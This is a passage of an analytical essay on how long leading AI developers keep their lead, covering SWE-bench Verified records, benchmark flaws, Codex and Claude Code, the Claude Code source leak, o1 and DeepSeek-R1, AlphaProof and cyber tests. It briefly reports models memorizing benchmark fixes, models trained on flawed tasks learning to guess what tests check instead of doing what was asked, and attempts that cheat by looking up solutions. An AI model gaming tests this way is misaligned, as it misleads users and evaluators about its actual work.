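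1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a hard problem has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 99.4%. The developer still has to pick out a correct attempt without seeing the hidden tests, but the project's existing tests eliminate many of the incorrect ones.

### Who led the test, and for how long

The record cannot start with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, because the test did not exist yet. It starts with an upgraded version in October. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the upgrade raised the model's score from 33.4% to 49.0%, above every other publicly available model. The table lists the main scores that followed:

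| Date | Model | Developer | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | 49.0% | |
| December 11, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 51.8% | hundreds of attempts |
| December 20, 2024 | o3 | OpenAI | 71.7% | not yet released |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 70.3% | 489 problems |
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 72.5% | |
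| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 74.9% | |
| September 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% | |
| November 19, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% | |
| November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 93.9% | not generally available |
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 87.6% | |

Google passed Claude's 49.0% after 50 days. However, its agent sampled hundreds of solutions and chose among them using existing tests and Gemini's judgment, as Basu Mallick and Korevec (2024) explain in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*. If that result is excluded, Claude's lead lasted 59 days, until OpenAI announced o3, which scored 71.7%. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* puts o3 22.8 points above o1, so o1 had scored 48.9%, 0.1 points below Claude.

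OpenAI then held first place for longer than Anthropic had. It had announced o3's score two months before Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower score of 70.3% as the leading one. Anthropic left 11 of the 500 problems out of that score because they did not work on its infrastructure, according to Data Phoenix. Opus 4 was the first Claude model to pass o3's announced score, 153 days after the announcement.

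For most of that time, though, users did not have access to o3, and Claude 3.7 was the best model available to them for 51 days. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April, it claimed the record only among models without a custom harness, and its evaluation left out 23 problems.

Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified (InfoQ, *Anthropic Introduces Claude 4 Family and Claude Code*, 2025), and Anthropic called it the world's best coding model (Beebom, *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark*). It stayed ahead for 77 days, until OpenAI announced a score of 74.9% for GPT‑5 (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). Anthropic regained first place that September with Sonnet 4.5 and held it for 51 days. That lead was also narrow, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro only one point lower (Wizwand, *Agentic Coding on SWE-Bench Verified (Pass@1)*).

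Opus 4.5's lead is harder to measure because two rivals scored within a point of its 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5, and Codesota gives its score as 80.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 80.6% in February 2026. A score near 80% on the benchmark's 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the three models were effectively tied. The website There's AI For That lists scores that companies reported up to May 20, 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. None of the rival scores near the top of that list equals 80.9%, which suggests that Opus 4.5 held a narrow lead for at least 177 days.

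Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 pulled clearly ahead in April 2026. insidejob (2026) notes that Mythos Preview was not generally available, so its score is weak evidence of what developers could use. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on this test in February, so its later models had no official scores that could end Anthropic's lead.

On these scores, Anthropic's lead lasts a full year only if we count the results it published after letting the model make several attempts and selecting the best. On that basis, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September, so GPT-5 never took first place and Anthropic led continuously from May 2025 to at least May 2026. But this compares Claude's selected attempts with rivals' ordinary ones. Even with that advantage, no single result passes the one-year test, because rivals reached 80.2% in February 2026, about nine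 months after Sonnet 4.

### Why the test lost its value

By 2026 a higher score no longer clearly meant a better programmer. OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many tests insisted on a detail that the request never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. A model that failed all 82 but solved everything else would score:

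(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Opus 4.7 scored four points above the highest score possible without passing any flawed problems, and Mythos Preview scored ten points above it. If both scores cover all 500 problems, Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the flawed ones and Mythos Preview about 50. A stronger model may be better at guessing details that the problems leave out, but it may also have memorized those details.

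The second explanation is plausible because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI got versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or problem texts from memory, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI was slightly behind Anthropic when it abandoned the test, which gave it a motive to criticize it. But it found the same memorization in its own model and published examples.

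OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public version had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores from different dates can also be hard to compare, even when the same tester produced them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026.

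In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's change. The following month Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives equal weight to a version of FrontierCode 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, and a set of technical questions. It compares 65 combinations of model and harness, runs every task three times, and gives no credit on FrontierCode for attempts that cheat by looking up solution material. Both rankings are only weeks old in their present form, so neither can show a long lead yet.

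### Preference and spending

In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, published in February 2025, Anthropic claimed that Sonnet had been the preferred model for developers worldwide since June 2024. It supported its claims about coding with praise from companies that had tried the new model early. Cursor, which makes a code editor, called Claude the best for real programming work "once again", so it had presumably rated another model higher for a while. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so this is weaker evidence than a survey.

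Palazzolo later reported in *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had pulled ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code in some respects and was catching up in usage. Developers approved 74.3% of the code that Codex wrote. However, approval rates depend on the task, so if developers give their hardest work to the agent they trust most, that agent may have more of its code rejected.

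The clearest reversal was at Rippling, an HR software company. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's models had done 57% of the coding work of Rippling's hundreds of engineers in May, and OpenAI's had done 16%. By October, OpenAI's models were doing most of it. The article attributes this to OpenAI's lower prices, so OpenAI's models may not have been better than Claude, but they were at least good enough for Rippling to move much of its work to them within five months.

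A supplier's share of the work can differ greatly from its share of the spending. If a company splits its coding equally between two suppliers and one charges twice as much, that supplier gets two thirds of the money. The evidence on spending is also less direct. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. Quartz called Anthropic dominant among business customers and developers, mainly because of Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. These reports suggest that Anthropic led in early 2026, but they don't separate coding from other business sales or show when the lead began.

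| Measure | Longest unbroken lead |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, until a rival clearly passed | OpenAI's o3, 153 days; Anthropic's Opus 4, 77 days |
| SWE-bench Verified, until a rival reported an equal score | Opus 4.5, at least 177 days, with near-ties after 17 |
| First place on SWE-bench Verified, counting selected attempts | Anthropic, at least a year |
| FrontierCode 2.0 and the Artificial Analysis index | too new to tell |
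| Developers' preference | Anthropic, perhaps two years from June 2024 |
| Customers' spending | Anthropic, probably for part of 2026; start unknown |

Claude's lead plausibly lasted well over a year only in developer preference, which isn't quite a capability. Developers can prefer Claude because it is better at something the tests don't measure, because they are used to it, or because they like the program around it.

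### What kept developers with Claude

Anthropic concentrated on everyday programming earlier than OpenAI did. It said that in developing Claude 3.7 it had put somewhat less effort into mathematics and programming contests, and more into the tasks businesses use models for. When OpenAI announced o3 two months earlier, it emphasized contest results, including 96.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition. o3 also scored higher than Claude 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified, so the contest work hadn't hurt its performance on that test. It may have hurt qualities the test doesn't measure, such as how easily other programmers can read the model's changes.

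Programming also suits reinforcement learning because tests can grade the work automatically. A developer can give the model an old version of a project, ask it to make a known fix, run the tests, and adjust the model toward the attempts that pass. The developer can repeat this as often as its computing power allows. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of this training it did. But the method was publicly known, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools, with roughly ten times as much training compute as before.

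Making good training tasks may be harder than knowing the method. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 of the problems were flawed. A model trained on such problems learns to guess what the tests check for instead of doing what the user asked. A company with better tasks could therefore have an advantage that outsiders would not see. It is plausible that Anthropic had this advantage, but there is no direct evidence that its tasks were better than OpenAI's.

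Of its advantages, Anthropic described user feedback most openly. It launched Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025, partly to learn how developers used Claude for coding and to improve later models. People who use an agent all day find failures that benchmarks miss. But Codex caught up while it had fewer users, which suggests that this advantage was not very strong.

Claude Code runs in a terminal, where it can search a project, edit files, run tests and submit changes. In early testing it completed tasks in one pass that would normally take a person more than 45 minutes. OpenAI matched the basic idea 51 days after Claude Code's release with its own terminal agent, Codex CLI, though OpenAI called it an experiment and it may have been much less finished.

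OpenAI's other priorities probably prolonged Anthropic's lead. In March 2026, OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the company would concentrate on coding and business customers (Tech Brew, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Simo called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The Decoder reported that OpenAI now thought launching many products at once had left it vulnerable. OpenAI announced the end of Sora about a week later.

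Test scores support the executives who blame distraction rather than a lack of ability, though executives may prefer that explanation anyway. OpenAI repeatedly produced the highest-scoring model while Anthropic was winning over developers. OpenAI seems to have been further behind in turning its models into a tool that programmers wanted to use all day.

### How Codex caught up

OpenAI had begun to improve Codex before Simo's announcement. On February 2, 2026, it launched a desktop app for managing its coding agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, reported that OpenAI had designed the app to be more intuitive than earlier versions of Codex and that pressure was growing to release agents that work on their own.

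A month later, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux told Fortune (2026) that Codex could also become useful to people who don't program. An agent that writes code can use that code to operate other software, for example to analyse a spreadsheet or build a financial model from several documents. Codex already had Skills, sets of written instructions that users could share and combine. Fortune noted that this strategy resembled Anthropic's.

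OpenAI then competed on price. Rippling's engineers moved most of their work to OpenAI between May and October, two to seven months after OpenAI changed its priorities. If they are typical, a well-funded rival needed only months to catch up commercially once it made coding its main goal. That would be consistent with rivals rediscovering capabilities quickly, and would mean Anthropic's lead lasted longer partly because OpenAI was focused on other things. But Rippling is only one company, and it may have been unusually sensitive to price.

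Distillation from Claude could also help a rival, but it would not explain the new app or the lower prices.

### The exposure of Claude Code's source code

Claude Code's source code could have helped sustain Anthropic's lead, but the company accidentally published it on March 30, 2026. Version 2.1.88, released that day, included a source map, a file that lets anyone turn the scrambled program back into readable code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, recovered the code and posted it online. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, put the total at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had exposed an early version of the program in a similar way in February 2025.

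The code showed how Claude Code's harness works, including how it tells the model to use tools and limits what the model can do. It also revealed unreleased features, such as a mode called Kairos in which the agent works autonomously. Some of the code supplied fake tools to spoil the data of anyone distilling Claude. Anthropic demanded the removal of more than 8,100 copies from GitHub, but by then many programmers had already studied the code.

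Claude's parameters did not leak, and the reports mention no training data or training methods. A competitor could therefore copy the harness, the program around the model, but not the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the model matters much more than the harness. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in Anthropic's test and between 77.8% and 79.0% in the three other harnesses, so replacing Anthropic's harness lowered its score by only two or three points. The harness may matter more in longer tasks, where the agent has to keep track of many files and recover from its own mistakes.

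OpenAI published Codex CLI's code at launch, almost a year before the exposure, so it evidently did not think its harness was worth keeping secret. OpenAI caught up with Claude Code even though Anthropic could read Codex CLI's code, which is a reason to doubt that a private harness sustained Anthropic's lead.

The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI learned from the exposed code. OpenAI's gains at Rippling came afterward, but it had launched the Codex app and decided to concentrate on coding before March 30. Lower prices are a simpler explanation for the gains. A rival that copied something useful would have legal reasons not to admit it. Secrecy about the harness probably made little difference, but the exposure doesn't show whether secrecy about training helped Anthropic, because those methods stayed private.

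### Do rivals catch up in the areas where they lag?

Coding could be a special case, or developers could generally improve most where they are weakest. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested the second possibility with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new release, they measured how far the developer had been behind its best rival in a category and how much its rating then improved. Their equation is:

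improvement = β × gap + developer's usual improvement in the category + category's general improvement that quarter

The last two terms remove differences unrelated to the gap, such as a quarter in which everyone improved at mathematics. The estimate of β is 0.48, so a developer that starts 10 points further behind tends to gain an extra 4.8 points. If a company is 50 points behind in coding and 10 points behind in writing, its next release should, other things being equal, improve by about 19 points more in coding.

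The standard error is about 0.12, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.25 to 0.71. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases. Random error could produce a similar pattern, because when a model's rating is too low by chance, the developer's next release will tend to look like a recovery. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone does not explain the result.

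The top of the ranking also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and the tenth model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Usage spread out as well on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of developers:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

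Here each s is one developer's share of the tokens. Four developers with equal shares give an effective number of 4, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the effective number is 1.9. The effective number on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The data cover all uses, not just coding, but only customers who chose to use OpenRouter.

Developers nevertheless kept some of their relative strengths. Raman and colleagues adjusted each rating for how good the developer was overall and how high ratings ran in that category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above its expected level in all eight quarters or below it in all eight. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, we would expect about one such case. The quarters aren't independent, since a developer's best model can stay the same for months, but 29 is still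 a large number.

OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the group containing Google and Meta, which was relatively weak in coding and mathematics. This may help explain why OpenAI was Anthropic's main challenger in coding. However, the lasting patterns that Raman and colleagues highlight for Anthropic are in English and instruction following, not coding.

The Arena mostly compares single answers in a chat, so these results apply only loosely to agents that work on a project for hours. The results are consistent with Codex's rapid improvement once OpenAI was clearly behind, but they cannot show that competition caused developers to catch up. They are also compatible with a company staying relatively strong in a subject after losing its absolute lead, so Claude could still be better at coding than at most other things even if OpenAI's models were just as good at coding.

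## Shorter leads since 2024: reasoning models, proofs and cyber capability

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, but no model since has stayed there for even 100. In Epoch AI's list, o1 and o1-mini have the longest stays since then, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84 days, GPT-5 at 61 and o3-pro at 58. Three advances in this period still looked as if they might give their developers lasting leads. OpenAI withheld the method behind its reasoning models, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. Only AlphaProof's lead lasted close to a year, partly because the Olympiad is held once a year.

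### First place, counted by developer

OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 held first place in succession for a total of 194 days. The table gives the same count for each time another developer took first place after GPT-4's lead ended. It uses scores Epoch AI had published by September 1, 2026, and adds the releases since then.

| Developer in first place | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 29, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 9, 2024 | 40 days |
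| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 20, 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 194–200 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3, April 16, 2025 | 16–22 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 23 days |
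| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | 86 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | 67 days |

(Two rows have ranges because Epoch AI's data sets date Gemini 2.5 Pro to either March 25 or March 31.) OpenAI led for about 84% of the time between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.2, but its longest unbroken lead was 216 days.

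The last rows use newer scores. Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By the *Epoch Brief* of November 11, Astra's score had risen to 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. About a week later, OpenAI roughly matched Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) tested these two top models on Epoch AI's own office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

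OpenAI's run from GPT-5.2 Pro would be close to a year if no rival had interrupted it. Whether one did depends on the version of the index:

| Version of the scores | What ended the run | Length |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 against 155.9 for GPT-5.3 Codex | 70 days |
| July 2026 | nothing so far; GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, Claude Fable 5 161.0 | still running |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 days |

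Under the July version, the run would probably have lasted 265 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 2 (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). GPT-6 Astra took first place back a day later. A very generous count would ignore that interruption and continue to Claude Fable 5.2, which gives 333 days, still a month short of a year.

It also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI lists without a general score. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified than any other model, so OpenAI's run may have ended then rather than two months later with Claude Fable 5.

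Other indexes can rank a different model first. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored it at 61 on Artificial Analysis' own general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. 李 quotes a user who thought OpenAI had retaken the lead after trailing the Fable models for a long time, though by Epoch AI's scores it had trailed them for less than three months.

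### How many of these changes are real?

Epoch AI gives each score a 90% range. The top-scoring model changed 17 times between GPT-4's release and June 2026, including changes between models from the same company. In 15 of those cases, the new leader's range overlapped with the old leader's. The exceptions were o1-mini and o1. The range for o1-mini starts at 133.0, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which is 130 by definition. The range for o1 starts at 140.9, almost three points above the top of o1-mini's.

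Models can improve despite the overlap. Every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was small enough to be noise, but the two models are almost 12 points apart. Because of the overlap, though, the exact day a lead ended is often arbitrary.

A stricter rule would end a developer's run only when a rival's whole range lay above that of its best model. No rival managed this between o1-mini's release and September 2026, so OpenAI would have led for almost two years. But the one-year test asks only when a rival equaled the leader's original result. On the September scores, with Lee's figure for GPT-6 Astra, that took:

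| Model | Score | First rival to equal it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | o1-mini | 84 days |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| o1 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98–104 days |
| o3 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 86 days |

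The longest of these leads, o3's, is uncertain because Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, too close to tell the two apart on this evidence. Leads typically last three to four months, and none since GPT-4's has come near a year.

### What OpenAI withheld about o1

If secrecy can protect a lead, it should have protected o1's, because OpenAI hid most of the method. The advance was large, so rivals had strong reason to want it. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived, compared with six points a year for models without the technique.

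OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024, and reported scores for the full o1, which was not yet available. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each.

OpenAI disclosed its general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of this training, and also rose with the time the model spent thinking about each question. The company published a handful of complete examples of the model's reasoning.

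OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the problems it was trained on, the amount of compute, or how it decided which chains of thought to reward. It also hid the chains of thought from users, who saw a model-written summary but were still charged for the hidden tokens. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals could still train on o1's final answers, but not on its long chains of thought, which would have been far more useful for distillation.

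Many outside researchers suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step, since OpenAI had published work on step-by-step grading in 2023. Either method would have made the system complicated to build.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, 2024, only 69 days after o1-preview. It released the finished DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025, with open weights and a paper that explained the training. These are some of the scores DeepSeek reported:

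| Benchmark | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 48.9% | 49.2% |

The AIME gap is too small to be meaningful, since the two 2024 exams contain only 30 problems in total. R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming and somewhat worse at science.

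The method was simpler than many people had expected. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that it had finished the month before, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. The model received mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem it wrote a group of solutions, and each solution earned a reward if the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer. The training then compared every solution with the rest of its group:

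advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of the model's 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. DeepSeek adjusted the parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

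R1-Zero received no examples of good reasoning. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, it used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 again on the whole set. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

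DeepSeek also tried tree search and grading each step, the two methods outsiders suspected OpenAI had used for o1, and reported that neither worked well at scale. So rivals who tried to infer o1's method from OpenAI's earlier papers may have lost some time.

### Why the secret lasted about four months

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1's scores and 46 days after OpenAI released the full model. DeepSeek does less well on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where R1 scores 139.7, above o1-preview and o1-mini but three points below o1. The ranges for R1 and o1 do not quite overlap. Google was the first to match o1 on the index, in March 2025. By both measures, the lead lasted between three and five months.

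DeepSeek already had the main tools. It had published its group-comparison method in February 2024, seven months before o1. The reinforcement learning was also cheap. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, but any large developer could afford sums of this size.

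Other rivals moved about as quickly. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. It scored 77.5% on AIME using a method similar to R1's, also without tree search or step-by-step grading. Two companies arrived at nearly the same method at the same time, which suggests that they had learned most of what they needed from OpenAI's announcement. They knew that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, and they had benchmark scores to aim for.

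Distillation is the main alternative explanation. OpenAI said in late January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-V3's training data probably included some ChatGPT text, if only because there was so much of it on the web. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and R1-Zero improved through its own attempts rather than by imitation. Distillation may have made the starting model better, but it does not easily explain the jump from 15.6% to 71.0%.

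OpenAI's internal lead was probably longer. In November 2023 the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people think was an early form of the same work. R1 came out 14 months after those reports. However, the reports described a system that could solve grade-school mathematics, which was much less capable than o1, and the 14-month figure compares OpenAI's internal date with DeepSeek's release date.

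GPT-3's public lead lasted at least 14 months, although OpenAI had published the method. OpenAI hid the method for o1, and rivals still needed only about four months to catch up. Secrecy had little effect against companies that already had a strong base model and a reason to hurry. The comparison doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because rivals were also much more willing to spend money by the time of o1.

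### AlphaProof and the mathematical olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best school students try to solve six hard proof problems over two days, each worth up to seven points. On July 25, 2024, DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's problems. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems in algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems.

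AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind had a Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and learned from each proof that passed Lean's check. During the olympiad it also generated variants of the problem at hand and trained on those. This took up to three days for a single problem, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. People also had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean.

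OpenAI announced on July 19, 2025 that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the next olympiad, for 35 points. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. DeepMind's lead lasted 359 days, counting from its first announcement to OpenAI's.

But the olympiad takes place only once a year, so the real gap may have been shorter. Other tests help narrow it down. In the spring of 2025, MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, had judges grade language models' proofs for the American olympiad, and the best model got about a quarter of the points. The same group found that the best publicly available model would have earned 31% at the 2025 international contest, less than half the 67% that DeepMind's two systems had earned together the year before. Those models had much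 less computing time than DeepMind's systems, which put them at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. OpenAI's unreleased model did far better, but the three people behind it described their work as a sprint of about two months.

A rival therefore probably caught up in the spring or early summer of 2025, after nine to twelve months. This is the longest of the newer leads, although it may not have lasted a full year.

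Fewer developers competed in formal proof than in language models generally, but DeepMind did have rivals. In July 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached silver standard with proofs in Lean, and the startup Harmonic reported Lean proofs for five of the six problems. DeepMind had outlined AlphaProof's method when it announced the system, but published the details only in November 2025, by which time all these rivals had caught up. OpenAI had not needed the details, because it had improved a general reasoning model until the model could do without Lean.

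Leads in mathematics have been brief since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the software engineering version, Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a different company led in each subject.

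### Claude Mythos Preview and cyber tests

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model seemed to have a large lead in finding and exploiting security flaws. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

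The lead lasted less than a month, according to AISI's first comparison. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, so OpenAI was ahead for ordinary customers.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in later AISI tests, in which a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network by itself. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

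Ten attempts per model is a very small sample. The two models succeeded nine times between them on the corporate network. If they were equally good, a given model would get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The industrial system is better evidence of a difference, because no model had completed it before.

Epoch AI also found Mythos Preview ahead when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5, which suggests a lead of four or five months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, which is a narrower skill than AISI's simulated attacks test.

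OpenAI had matched or beaten Mythos Preview on at least one such test by September 3, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's lead therefore lasted between less than a month and about five months, depending on how it is counted.

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview itself as well as to its method, but this made little difference to OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it must have done most of the work before the announcement. The two companies seem to have reached similar abilities in parallel.

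Leads of this kind are becoming harder to measure. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have outpaced benchmarks built from staged puzzles or known flaws. The main Epoch Capabilities Index is of little help because it excludes many of Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4 and about seven months to match o1, which Alibaba's Qwen3 did in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight index points since January 2026.

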